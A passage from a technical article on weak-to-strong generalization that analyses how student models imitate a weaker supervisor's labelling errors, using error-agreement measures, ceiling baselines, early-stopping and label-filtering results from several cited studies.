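Both trends can occur at once. For example, two weak models might each be wrong on 400 of 1,000 yes-or-no items and share 200 of those mistakes, which gives a CAPA of 0.17. Two strong models might each be wrong on 100 items and share 50. Their CAPA is higher, at 0.44, because sharing half their mistakes is less likely by chance when mistakes are rare. One of the strong models might be wrong on only 80 of a weak model's 400 mistakes. Error agreement with that weak model would then be 0.2 for the strong model and 0.5 for the other weak model, even though the strong models are more similar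 to each other than the weak ones are.

The rise in similarity matters more when the supervisor is nearly as capable as the student. Such a supervisor would make fewer mistakes, but the student would probably make a larger share of them on its own, so high error agreement would be weaker evidence of copying.

### Subtracting the strong ceiling

The strong ceiling gives a more direct estimate of what the student would have got wrong anyway, because it starts from the same pretrained model but never sees the supervisor's mistakes. If the student gives the supervisor's wrong answer on 60% of supervisor-wrong items and the ceiling does so on 25% of the same items, then

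0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35

and 0.35 is the part of the error agreement attributable to the weak labels. With 300 supervisor-wrong items, the student repeats 180 of the mistakes and the ceiling 75, a difference of 105. Misleading items, errors in the answer key and shared pretraining affect the ceiling too, so the subtraction removes most of their effect. On a task with many possible answers, the ceiling's count should include only the items on which it gives the supervisor's particular wrong answer.

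Imitation accounts for only part of the difference. Wrong labels can also make a student worse in general, including on items the supervisor got wrong. One way to allow for this is to train another copy of the model on correct labels with the same share flipped at random. Suppose this copy is wrong on 32% of the supervisor-wrong items. Then 0.07 of the 0.35 would come from having that many wrong labels of any kind, and the remaining 0.28 from the pattern in this supervisor's errors.

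The result is also a net figure. A student may pick up 120 of the supervisor's mistakes and avoid 15 that the ceiling makes, which leaves the same difference of 105. Comparing the two models item by item would show both numbers, although some of the differences between them would be noise. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on a different random half of the training data, about a tenth of the predictions changed. Training several ceilings would show how much of the difference exceeds this variation.

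No weak-to-strong study appears to have reported this subtraction. Burns and colleagues trained the ceiling models it requires, as does anyone who calculates a PGR. The only extra work is to keep each model's answers and compare them on the items the supervisor got wrong.

### A rough estimate from published averages

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives enough detail for an approximate calculation. On average, the supervisors were right on 79.2% of test items and the ceilings on 86.3%, and at least one of the two was right on 89.2%. These totals determine the shares in the table. Goel and colleagues report the student's accuracy for each group of items.

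| Test items | Share of all items | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and ceiling right | 76.3% | 97% |
| Only supervisor right | 2.9% | 42% |
| Only ceiling right | 10.0% | 72% |
| Supervisor and ceiling wrong | 10.8% | 12% |

The supervisor was wrong on 20.8% of items, and the ceiling was also wrong on 10.8% of all items within that group, an error agreement of 0.52. The student was wrong on 28% of the items that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling got right, and on 88% of those that both got wrong. Together these make up about 12.3% of all items, an error agreement of 0.59, which is only 0.07 higher than the ceiling's.

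This estimate is rough because it combines averages over 12 pairs and 15 tasks. Recombining the four groups gives a student accuracy of 83.9%, but the reported figure is 82.5%. If the missing 1.4 points of error all fell on items the supervisor got wrong, the student's error agreement would be about 0.66 and the difference 0.14. The ceiling would still account for nearly four-fifths of the student's error agreement.

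These students trained with the confidence loss, which reduces imitation, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably leave a larger difference. The ceilings were also not perfectly matched to the students, because the ceilings trained on the data the supervisors had learned from, not the data the supervisors labelled. The models were much closer in size than OpenAI's most distant pairs. A far more capable ceiling would probably make fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, so copying could produce a larger difference.

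The table also shows that the weak labels influenced the student both toward errors and toward correct answers. When the ceiling was right, the student was wrong on 28% of items if the supervisor was wrong and on about 3% if the supervisor was right. When the ceiling was wrong, the student was right on 42% of items if the supervisor was right and on 12% if the supervisor was wrong. Differences in item difficulty explain some of this, since items that both models get right are probably easier. But the student may well have learned some correct answers from the supervisor that the ceiling never learned, in which case the strong ceiling is not an upper limit.

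The student gave the supervisor's wrong answer on about 44% of the training items that only the ceiling got right, compared with 28% of such items in the test set, so some of the copying was specific to the training examples.

### Controls in distillation experiments

The closest published comparison comes from particle physics. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small models to identify which sprays of particles in a collider came from a top quark. They paired six teachers with five students, and also trained each student without a teacher, on the correct labels alone. The student without a teacher serves the same purpose as the strong ceiling.

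In all 30 pairs, the student with a teacher repeated more of that teacher's false positives than the same student without one. The researchers made the comparison fairer by setting every model's threshold so that it accepted half of the true top-quark jets. When two teachers disagreed on a background jet, a student was more likely to wrongly accept it if its own teacher had accepted it. General damage from poor labels would not produce that pattern, so this is good evidence that students copy particular mistakes.

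Most of these teachers were larger and more accurate than their students, and the students also trained on the correct labels, which had 30% of the weight in the loss. In two of the 30 pairs, the teacher was slightly weaker than the same student trained without distillation. Those students copied mistakes too, but still became more accurate overall. Across the experiment, distillation removed many more false positives than it added, so evidence of copying does not imply that the teacher did more harm than good.

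*Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema, 2020) suggests that a student can copy errors typical of its teacher's type of model, as well as errors specific to that teacher. The study trained a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, on the outputs of an LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer's errors became more like its teacher's, and also more like those of a separate LSTM not used in its training. A control that compares the student with a different supervisor of the same type, as Stanton and colleagues did for image networks, could therefore mistake some copied errors for errors the models share anyway. The strong ceiling avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from a supervisor.

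### The untrained student as a baseline

Another possible baseline is the student before it trains on weak labels. This baseline requires no second training run, and it requires correct labels only for the test items. Comparing the student before and after training also shows directly what changed when it saw the weak labels.

Training on weak labels also teaches the student the task, which complicates a comparison with the untrained student. A pretrained model may have the relevant knowledge but not use it because the format is unfamiliar, so its answers may be close to guesses. If the untrained student in the earlier example guessed, its error agreement would be about 0.50. Subtracting that from 0.60 would leave 0.10, while the ceiling comparison leaves 0.35. A student whose error agreement ended at 0.40 would have a negative difference even if it had copied some mistakes, because learning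 the task removed more errors than copying added.

Goel and colleagues reduced this problem by training a simple classifier on top of the pretrained student to get its initial answers. But the classifier's average accuracy was 75.1%, about 11 points below the ceiling's, so the two baselines would still give different results.

The untrained student is more useful for individual items. If it answers an item correctly before training and gives the supervisor's wrong answer afterwards, the error appeared during training. Some switches will happen by chance, so the switch rate should be compared with that of the ceiling, which starts from the same answers, trains on correct labels, and still gets a few items wrong that it first got right. If the student switches to the wrong answer on 20% of the supervisor-wrong items it first got right, and the ceiling does so on 6%, the extra 14 percentage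 points are errors that training on correct labels would have avoided.

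## How imitation of errors changes with training length

A student's error agreement can change during training. The student may answer an item correctly at one point, then give the supervisor's wrong answer to it a few hundred steps later. A single measurement at the end of training does not show this change.

### Memorised and generalised errors

Suppose a supervisor labels the review "not bad at all" as negative, and a student trains on that label. The student may memorise the label for that one review, or it may learn that any review containing "bad" is negative. In the second case, it will repeat the supervisor's mistake on reviews it has never seen.

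Memorising individual labels and learning a general rule for the supervisor's errors both lower the training loss and raise the student's agreement with wrong labels in the training data. Only the general rule raises error agreement on held-out items, because a memorised label doesn't help the student predict the label of a new review. The gap between training and held-out error agreement therefore gives a rough estimate of memorisation, which probably accounts for most of the gap in the experiment by Goel and colleagues.

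Held-out error agreement can rise within a single epoch, or pass through the training data. A student can learn a rule without seeing any example twice, whereas it needs repetition to memorise most individual examples, which is why overfitting is usually associated with many epochs. If the supervisor makes the "bad" mistake on 1% of 50,000 reviews, the student sees about 50 examples of it in the first tenth of the first epoch and another 450 before any review repeats.

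Imitation of the supervisor's errors is convenient to measure during the first epoch, because each item is held out until the student trains on it. If researchers know an item's correct label, they can count the student's answer just before that update toward error agreement.

### OpenAI's training curves

Burns and colleagues tracked students' test accuracy during training. In reward modeling, students made one pass through the data, so they never saw the same comparison twice, although the same chatbot reply could appear in several comparisons. When student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy typically rose until the end of training. When the gap was larger, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end.

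To measure how much training past the best point reduced the performance gap recovered (PGR), the researchers found where accuracy on the correct test labels was highest in each run and compared the PGR there with the PGR at the end of training. For the language datasets, where students trained for up to two epochs, they also compared it with the PGR at the point where the student best matched the weak labels on a validation set.

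| Task and students | Compared with | Approximate PGR gain from stopping at the best point |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | End of training | 5 points |
| Language datasets | End of training | 15 points |
| Language datasets | Best match to weak labels | 10 points |
| Language datasets, large gaps, ordinary training | Best match to weak labels | 15 points |
| Language datasets, large gaps, confidence loss | Best match to weak labels | 5 points |

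Five points is a substantial gain in reward modeling, where students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. On the language datasets, stopping training when the student best matched the weak labels recovered only about a third of what students lost by training to the end. Early stopping had much less to recover when students were trained with the confidence loss, which is consistent with that loss's purpose of reducing the influence of labels the student disagrees with.

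A student's accuracy can fall during training because it copies more of the supervisor's mistakes or because it makes new errors on items the supervisor got right. To tell these apart, Burns and colleagues tracked the student's agreement with the supervisor during training on three datasets. When the labels came from a real weak model, the student often generalized at first and then learned the supervisor's errors. Students learned errors faster when the errors followed an easy pattern, such as being placed on the longest inputs.

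The decline appears at large gaps, even though larger students repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, because a large student has more room to get worse. Suppose a large student repeats 25% of the mistakes at its best point and 40% at the end of training, while a small student repeats 60% throughout. Only the large student has overfitted to the supervisor, but it still repeats fewer mistakes than the small one.

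Burns and colleagues also tried other ways to limit imitation. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard methods for reducing overfitting, did not significantly improve results, and neither did restricting fine-tuning to a small, low-rank change in the weights. Adding random noise to the weak labels made students match the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but did not improve their final results.

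### Why stopping on correct labels is only a diagnostic

Burns and colleagues describe stopping training at the best test accuracy as cheating, because it uses the correct labels. The experiments simulate a situation in which nobody has those labels, and anyone who did could train on them directly.

Stopping at the best point in training shows that the student was better earlier than at the end. For example, a student that peaks at a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.40 and finishes at 0.25 could do the task better than its final score suggests. In reward modeling, stopping at the best point added to the gain from first training the model on the text of the conversations without the preference labels. Late overfitting and poor initial adaptation to the task therefore seem to be partly separate problems.

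A validation set with weak labels can't reliably find the best point because it rewards the student for learning the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no validation items:

| | Midway through training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement where supervisor is right | 650 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Agreement where supervisor is wrong | 120 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
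| Total agreement | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| Student accuracy | 83.0% | 78.5% |

Someone who could see only the weak labels would choose the end of training, although the student was more accurate midway.

The reported gains are probably a little too high. Each accuracy measurement contains some noise, so the highest of many is likely to be an overestimate. If the supervisor and ceiling are 10 points apart, overestimating accuracy by half a point adds 5 points to the PGR. Taking the median over many pairs of models doesn't remove this bias because it is always upward. Burns and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect it to be slight. Noise also would not produce the sustained declines at large gaps.

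### Learning the task first and the errors later

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how a student can improve and then get worse. Each of its artificial images has three patches, two with clues to the correct label and one with random background. In the main simulation, 40% of the images have only easy clues, 30% have only hard clues, and 30% have one of each.

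The weak model is linear and adds up a score for each patch. A hard clue can appear in a positive or a negative form, and a linear model gives the two forms opposite scores, so it can't learn that both mean the same thing. The weak model gets nearly every image with an easy clue right and guesses on the rest, so it should be right about 40 + 30 + 15 = 85% of the time, and after training it scored 85.1%. The strong model is a small neural network that can learn the two forms separately.

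The student can learn the hard clues from the weak labels, even though its supervisor never learned them. Of every 100 images, 30 have both kinds of clue, and their labels are almost always correct. Another 30 have only hard clues, and about 15 of their labels are correct. The label is therefore correct on about 45 of the 60 images with a hard clue.

Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, the student reaches a point early in training where it gives the true answer on every training image. It then matches all the correct weak labels and none of the wrong ones, so its agreement with the labels equals the supervisor's accuracy. Its error on new images is close to zero. In a simulation with 20,000 weak labels, the student reached nearly perfect test accuracy early in training. Further training improved its fit to the weak labels but lowered its test accuracy.

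The later decline is an experimental result with an informal explanation, not part of the proof. The explanation rests on how much each label pulls on the student. Under the logistic loss they use, the pull is one minus the probability that the student gives to the label. Take 1,000 labels, of which 800 are correct:

- At the start, the student gives every answer a probability of 0.5. The correct labels have a total pull of 800 × 0.5 = 400 and the wrong ones 200 × 0.5 = 100.
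- Later, the student gives the true answer a probability of 0.95. The correct labels now have a total pull of 800 × 0.05 = 40 and the wrong ones 200 × 0.95 = 190.

Once the student has learned the task, most of the remaining gradient comes from the supervisor's errors. If those errors have nothing in common, their gradients point in different directions, and the student can fit them only by memorising individual items. In this image dataset, however, the wrong labels are concentrated on images with only hard clues. Their gradients all oppose what the student has learned about those clues, so the student may begin to forget how to use them.

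Test accuracy can't distinguish forgetting from imitation here. A student that forgot the hard clues would guess on 30% of the images and score about 85%, and so would a student that copied the supervisor exactly. Copying is possible in principle because the weak model's guesses on images with only hard clues depend mainly on the background patch, in the same way every time. Held-out error agreement would distinguish the two, since it would be near 0.5 for a guessing student and near 1 for a copying one.

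When data is scarce, the student relies mostly on memorising the backgrounds of individual images. It eventually fits every weak label, right or wrong. If it has also learned the hard clues, it still does well on new images, which is called benign overfitting. If it hasn't, the overfitting is harmful. Oh and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the quantity

n · p² · h⁴ / (s⁴ · d)

where n is the number of weak labels, p is the share of images with both kinds of clue, h is the strength of the hard clue, s is the strength of the noise, and d is the number of dimensions in each patch. Overfitting is benign when this is above some constant and harmful when it is below another. In the simulations, it was about 0.5 for 75 weak labels and 13.5 for 2,000. The student fitted all 75 labels and did no better than its supervisor on new images, but with 2,000 labels it ended up more accurate than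 its supervisor.

A test with handwritten digits showed a similar but less certain pattern. Oh and colleagues made some digits very dark to serve as hard clues and trained every student for 300 epochs. The student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. These are averages of five runs, and the standard deviation of student accuracy between runs was 1.2 to 4 points, so the rise and fall could partly be chance.

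### More weak labels instead of more training steps

During a single epoch, every additional training step also uses new weak labels. The decline in OpenAI's reward modeling runs could therefore come from more steps, more labels, or both. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* isolates the effect of the number of labels by always training the student to convergence, where further training changes nothing.

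In the simpler case, the supervisor and student are both linear models with p adjustable coefficients. If the student has at least p weak labels, the only solution that fits them all is the supervisor itself. With fewer labels, many solutions fit, and the training rule selects the one with the smallest coefficients, which keeps part of the supervisor and discards the rest. With very few labels, the student loses too much of what the supervisor got right, but adding too many makes it copy most of the supervisor's errors.

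The best number of labels depends on how unevenly the inputs vary. The mathematical model orders the input directions by variance and gives direction i a variance of i^(−α), so a larger α concentrates the variation in fewer directions. When α is between 1 and 2, a student whose number of labels is any fixed fraction of p beats its supervisor if p is large. When α is slightly above 2, the student also needs more than a minimum number of labels. In simulations with 400 coefficients and α = 2.2, the student began to beat its supervisor at about 38 weak labels, and its advantage is provably gone at 400. When the supervisor's own training labels were noisier, the student also won in a small range below three labels.

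Student width matters in a second case, where each model sees the input through a set of random features. How much supervisor error reaches the student then depends on whichever is smaller, the number of weak labels or the number of student features. For example, if the input has 400 dimensions, of which 20 matter for the task, and the supervisor has 16 features and the student 320, the paper's formulas predict that the student outperforms the supervisor with between about 45 and 143 weak labels. It does so again beyond about 650 labels, where its limited width has become the constraint and additional labels only help.

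A wider student can do better or worse, depending on the number of weak labels. If labels are scarce, extra width helps once the width passes a threshold. If they are plentiful, the student needs enough width to learn the task but not enough to reproduce the supervisor's errors. With more than 400 features and more than 400 labels, it would copy the supervisor exactly.

Unlike language models, these models predict numbers, have no pretraining, and keep their features fixed. The result still shows that a student can beat its supervisor without stopping early. It also suggests that a stopping point chosen on one dataset may not suit a larger one.

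### Large networks that gain nothing from stopping early

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) report image experiments in which large networks memorised unpredictable labels without getting worse on new images. The training set had 2,800 pictures of cats and 2,800 of dogs, all correctly labelled, and 1,400 of automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They trained networks of several types and sizes, most of them for 1,500 epochs, and tested them on 2,000 new pictures of cats and dogs.

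The test error of smaller, shallower networks fell at first and then rose as they memorised the automobile labels, as the usual account of overfitting predicts. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test accuracy only after they had fitted all the automobile labels, and it hardly declined afterward, so stopping early gave them no visible benefit.

The result held when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová changed the loss function and added randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images. It also held when they put the random labels on cats and dogs instead of automobiles. This check was important because a network might learn to treat automobiles as a separate group that has no effect on its answers about cats and dogs.

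They then found a precise condition for early stopping to help in a simpler type of model, a kernel method, which predicts from a new input's similarity to the training inputs. The similarity measure has a linear part of strength a², which learns the shared rule, and a nonlinear part of strength b², which makes it possible to fit individual labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, early stopping helps exactly when

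a/b > 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

With 20% random labels, the threshold is about 0.83. Below it, test error keeps falling until the model has fitted every label. For one kernel, stopping early helps only if more than about 26% of the labels are random, which means about 13% are wrong, since half of the random labels are right by chance. The number of training examples affects the size of the benefit but not whether there is one. The plotted benefits for that kernel were only a few tenths of a percentage point.

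The theory shows that such behavior is possible, but it doesn't explain how large networks develop it. The networks also trained from scratch for hundreds of epochs, while OpenAI's students were extensively pretrained and then trained for one or two epochs on most tasks.

### Whether random noise and supervisor errors behave alike

A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, because no rule predicts them. When a supervisor's errors are systematic, the network can also learn a rule that carries over to new items. This difference may explain why the image results seem to conflict with OpenAI's training curves.

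A large network may have enough capacity to memorise random exceptions without disturbing the rest of what it has learned, but this does not protect it against imitating its supervisor's errors, because the same capacity may help it learn when the supervisor goes wrong. Burns and colleagues similarly describe the errors in their weak labels as much harder to deal with than uniform noise, because those errors depend on the input.

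The image results weaken one explanation of OpenAI's curves, that fitting wrong labels always harms a model. If large networks can fit random labels without losing accuracy, a decline within one epoch is more likely to come from the student learning a general pattern in the supervisor's errors. The control described earlier, a copy of the student trained on randomly flipped labels, would test this directly. If only the student trained on real weak labels declined, the pattern in the errors would be responsible.

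In simulations by Oh and colleagues, a student trained on 2,000 weak labels fitted all of its supervisor's mistakes and still outperformed the supervisor. When the student had 20,000 labels from the same supervisor, fitting the mistakes removed that advantage. Errors that act like noise in a small experiment might therefore not do so with ten times the data.

### Removing wrong labels instead of stopping early

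Another way to reduce overfitting is to remove some of the wrong labels before training. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and MATH, a more difficult set. They used Llama 3 8B to supervise Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B to supervise DeepSeek 67B.

The supervisor answered each question ten times. The researchers kept the questions where its most common answer appeared often enough, and trained the student on those questions and answers. The trained student then answered each discarded question several times. The researchers added its consistent answers to the training set and trained the original strong model again on the combined data.

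| | Ordinary training | Filtered labels | Filtered and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2% (PGR 7.2%) | 80.3% (PGR 98.6%) | 81.5% (PGR 120.5%) |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4% (PGR 51.4%) | 71.1% (PGR 83.3%) | 72.9% (PGR 90.0%) |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8% (PGR 65.9%) | 21.2% (PGR 119.5%) | 21.8% (PGR 126.8%) |

Shi and colleagues report that PGR rose from 36% to 121% for Llama 3 on MATH. These figures don't fit the accuracies they give, because equal gains in accuracy should raise PGR by equal amounts, and in their results they don't.

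The PGRs make the improvements look larger than they are. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the supervisor and ceiling were less than 6 points apart, so a 6.3-point gain in accuracy raised the PGR by 113 points. On MATH, relabelling raised DeepSeek's PGR by 7 points with only three more correct answers out of 500. A PGR above 100% also means the student did better than the model trained on correct answers, so that model was not a true ceiling.

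Filtering had limited benefits. A stricter filter left more accurate labels but easier questions. Average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student's own answers also needed filtering. In one setting, adding all of them lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 78.8%, while adding only the consistent ones raised it to 81.5%. Burns and colleagues had less success with a more severe filter that kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. It helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

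Shi and colleagues attribute the poor results of ordinary training to overfitting on wrong labels. Their accuracies are consistent with this explanation, but removing wrong labels should help a student whether it was memorising them, learning a rule from them, or getting worse in general. Their filter may even make the remaining errors easier to imitate. Asking the supervisor ten times exposes only its occasional mistakes, because a mistake it makes every time looks like a confident answer. The filtered data would contain fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be systematic.

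## Experiments with errors built to be easy or impossible to predict

With a real weak supervisor, researchers can't choose how predictable the errors are, and they usually can't tell which errors a given student could learn. Burns and colleagues avoided these problems by building labels with known patterns of error. They kept the accuracy of the labels the same and changed which ones were wrong, so the number of mistakes could not explain any difference between the resulting students.

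### A supervisor that the student can simulate exactly

The simplest experiment uses SciQ, a set of science questions. Burns and colleagues ran the SciQ items through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and saved its activations, which turned each item into a list of numbers. They then trained linear classifiers on these lists. The classifier M_k uses only the first k numbers, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results:

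score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k·x_k + b

The classifier gives one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The weak supervisor is a classifier with a small k, and the strong student is one with a larger k. The student can always reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the supervisor's k numbers the same weights and the rest a weight of zero, so it can in principle predict every supervisor mistake. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 items and then gave hard labels to another 13,000, which the student trained on.

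These students did not do much better than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were correct, so most of the students' errors were ones the supervisors had also made. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

For comparison, they took the correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels, because the students could not predict which ones were flipped.

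Burns and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of error. They started with the labels of M_300, the classifier that uses 300 numbers, and flipped varying shares of them at random. Students that used all the numbers recovered roughly the accuracy of M_300, because they removed the random flips but kept M_300's own mistakes.

Random label flips can therefore give a student a positive PGR even if it repeats every one of M_300's mistakes. Suppose M_300 is right on 75% of items and the ceiling model on 80%. Flipping a random fifth of M_300's labels leaves 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of them correct. A student that averages out the flips and reproduces M_300's original labels scores 75%. Measured from the accuracy of the labels it trained on, its PGR is (75 − 65) / (80 − 65) = 0.67. Labels from a group of human raters could produce the same result if the student averages out individual slips and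 learns the biases that the raters share.

The set-up favors imitation in one respect, because the student can represent its supervisor perfectly but probably can't represent the correct answers perfectly. On a group of the language tasks, linear classifiers trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model gave 82%. The opposite may be true of a fine-tuned student, since the task may be closer to what it learned in pretraining than the supervisor's behavior is. The linear experiment therefore shows what happens when the supervisor is easier to fit than the correct answers, and is weaker evidence about students that could fit either.

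### Six label sets with the same error rate

Burns and colleagues next fine-tuned language models on several sets of labels for each dataset. One set came from a real weak model. They made each of the others by flipping just enough of the correct labels to match the weak model's error rate.

| Label set | Where the wrong labels fall | What a student must learn to copy them |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | The small model's own mistakes | How the small model goes wrong |
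| Random | Anywhere | Nothing that works on new items |
| Longest prompts | Items with the most characters | Reverse the answer on long items |
| Shortest prompts | Items with the fewest characters | Reverse the answer on short items |
| Ceiling least confident | Items the strong ceiling is least sure of | Reverse the answer when unsure |
| Ceiling confidently correct | Items the ceiling gets right with most confidence | Reverse the answer on the clearest items |

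The length rules produce errors that are easy to learn. Burns and colleagues also wanted both hard-to-learn and adversarial errors, and the two sets based on the ceiling's confidence are apparently meant to provide them.

The PGRs varied widely between label sets with identical accuracy. Burns and colleagues plot them for each dataset but don't give averages, so no single number shows how much a length rule lowers PGR compared with random noise. They conclude that both the outcome of ordinary training and the benefit of their methods depend critically on the structure of the errors.

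Agreement during training, tracked on three datasets, partly explains these differences. Students copied the length rule early and a real weak model's errors later. With random flips and some of the other label sets, students often kept improving throughout training, learning the correct part of the signal without ever modelling the errors.

How a student's final agreement with the weak labels relates to its accuracy depends on the kind of errors in the labels. If a share p of the labels is correct and the rest are random flips, a student with accuracy a should agree with them on a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p) of new items. With p at 0.8, a perfect student agrees on only 80%. If the wrong labels all fall on long prompts instead, a student that has learned this rule can agree on nearly 100%, but its accuracy is only about 80%. Rising agreement therefore indicates rising accuracy when the errors are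 random flips, up to the 80% limit, but agreement above 80% under the length rule means the student is reproducing some of the errors.

The errors in real weak labels fall between these two extremes. When an error pattern takes a while to learn, the student can start using what it already knows about the task before it learns to copy the errors. This is consistent with the finding that larger students repeat fewer of a small model's natural mistakes.

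The label sets differ not only in how predictable their errors are but also in how much they conflict with what the student has already learned, which complicates the comparison. Suppose there are 1,000 items, 200 of them have wrong labels, and the strong ceiling is right on 900. The following invented figures show how well the ceiling would match each set of labels without having trained on any of them.

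| Label set | Ceiling right on the 200 flipped items | Ceiling right on the other 800 | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 180 | 720 | 74% |
| Ceiling least confident | 120 | 780 | 86% |
| Ceiling confidently correct | 200 | 700 | 70% |

When the wrong labels fall on items the ceiling is unsure of, its agreement with the labels is higher than their 80% accuracy, although it has copied nothing. It gets many of the same items wrong because they are hard. These labels can also do less harm to a student trained on them, since it would have got 80 of the 200 mislabeled items wrong even with correct labels. When the wrong labels fall on the clearest items, they can do more harm at the same error rate, because all 200 contradict an answer that the student could easily have got right.

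Random flips and length rules are easier to compare because neither depends on the ceiling. But length may be related to difficulty. When Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how hard questions were, it tended to rate longer ones as harder, although the extra context may make some of them easier for a small model.

Label format could also affect comparisons between built errors and real ones. The weak model's labels on these datasets are probabilities, and Burns and colleagues found them generally well calibrated. A wrong label of 0.55 shows the student that the supervisor was nearly undecided, whereas a flipped correct label is presumably a hard 0 or 1, which gives no sign of uncertainty. The linear experiment avoids this problem because all its labels are hard.

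Li and Cai found a similar gap between the accuracy of labels and their usefulness when they simulated many supervisors. They ranked the supervisors twice, once by each supervisor's accuracy and once by the accuracy of a student trained on its labels. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors were structured. The students were linear models and the data were artificial, and Li and Cai do not establish how often real supervisors behave this way.

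### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues gave the student the weak label as part of the input. They added text to every prompt that stated the weak model's answer as an opinion, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then imitate the supervisor perfectly just by repeating that opinion.

| | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
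|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | PGR about 0.2 | PGR 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | PGR about 0.8 | PGR 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With ordinary training, weak-to-strong generalization disappeared almost completely. The confidence loss kept very little of its benefit on average, but results varied widely around 0.046 across tasks, and Burns and colleagues report meaningful generalization on several.

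The confidence loss probably did so badly because the student had already learned to repeat the sentence in the prompt by the time the loss reached full strength. Suppose the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the student has learned to do the same. The student's prediction rounds to 0, so with α at 0.75 the blended training label is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.05. This label pushes the student further toward the supervisor's mistake than the weak label alone would.

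This experiment gives the clearest causal evidence that predictability matters. The items and labels, including the wrong ones, are the same as in the original tasks. One added sentence makes the supervisor's mistakes predictable, and the PGR falls to about zero. The comparison between label sets can't isolate predictability, because moving the wrong labels to other items also changes how hard the mislabeled items are.

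However, the added sentence makes the supervisor's correct labels predictable as well as its mistakes. Copying the stated opinion is easier than doing the task, so the student can fit the labels without using its own knowledge, even where the supervisor is right. A real supervisor's errors may be only partly predictable, or predictable only after a lot of training. Burns and colleagues did not test intermediate levels of predictability. They could have made the stated opinion match the weak label on, for example, 70%, 80% or 90% of items and measured the PGR at each level.

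A student with a PGR of zero may still know how to do the task. It may have learned to follow the sentence in the prompt, and would stop doing so if the sentence were missing. Testing the same student on prompts without the sentence would settle this. Testing it on prompts that state the wrong answer to items the supervisor got right would show whether it follows the sentence or has learned something more general about the supervisor.

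Training matters here because a model does not always repeat a label it can see. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) puts an item's human label in the prompt, asks the model to copy it, and treats a failure to copy as a sign that the annotator may have made a mistake. That model was not rewarded for copying the annotator, whereas the students of Burns and colleagues were rewarded for copying their supervisor on every training item.

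### Shortcuts that a supervisor learns from unbalanced data

Errors that follow a length rule are systematic, but no supervisor would make them. More natural systematic errors come from spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but not in general. For example, if nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand in pastures and nearly all the camels in deserts, a classifier may learn to judge by the background. It will then tend to misclassify cows in deserts.

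*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied what students learn from such supervisors, using four image datasets. The misleading feature was the background in three of them and involved age and gender in the other. Images that break the usual link, such as the cow in the desert, form a minority group, which made up 5% of the original training data in two datasets, 0.5% in another and 0% in the last. The supervisors and students came from five pretrained image models, and training changed only the final classification layer.

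The researchers varied the minority group's share separately in the supervisor's training data and in the student's. They measured the student's gain, meaning its test accuracy minus the supervisor's. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had trained on the original, unbalanced data, students gained on all four datasets if their data was as unbalanced as the supervisor's, but the gain shrank as the researchers added more minority items.

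It may seem odd that more balanced data should make a student worse. One reason is that it exposes the student to more of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a biased supervisor is right on 95% of ordinary items and 60% of minority items:

- If 5% of the student's data comes from the minority group, 93.25% of its labels are correct, and wrong labels on minority items make up 2% of the data.
- If half comes from the minority group, 77.5% of its labels are correct, and wrong labels on minority items make up 20% of the data.

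Both students have the same supervisor, but the second is trained on the supervisor's characteristic mistake ten times as often. This changes both the number of wrong labels and the evidence for the pattern behind them, so these experiments do not isolate predictability, which the built label sets were meant to do.

Liu and colleagues also derive the effect mathematically for linear models that predict numbers. Let η_ℓ, η_u and η_t be the minority share in the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data. In the simplest case, the supervisor and student represent the background in completely different ways, and the student has plenty of weak labels. Apart from a common factor, their errors are then

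supervisor: p + m(η_t − η_ℓ)²

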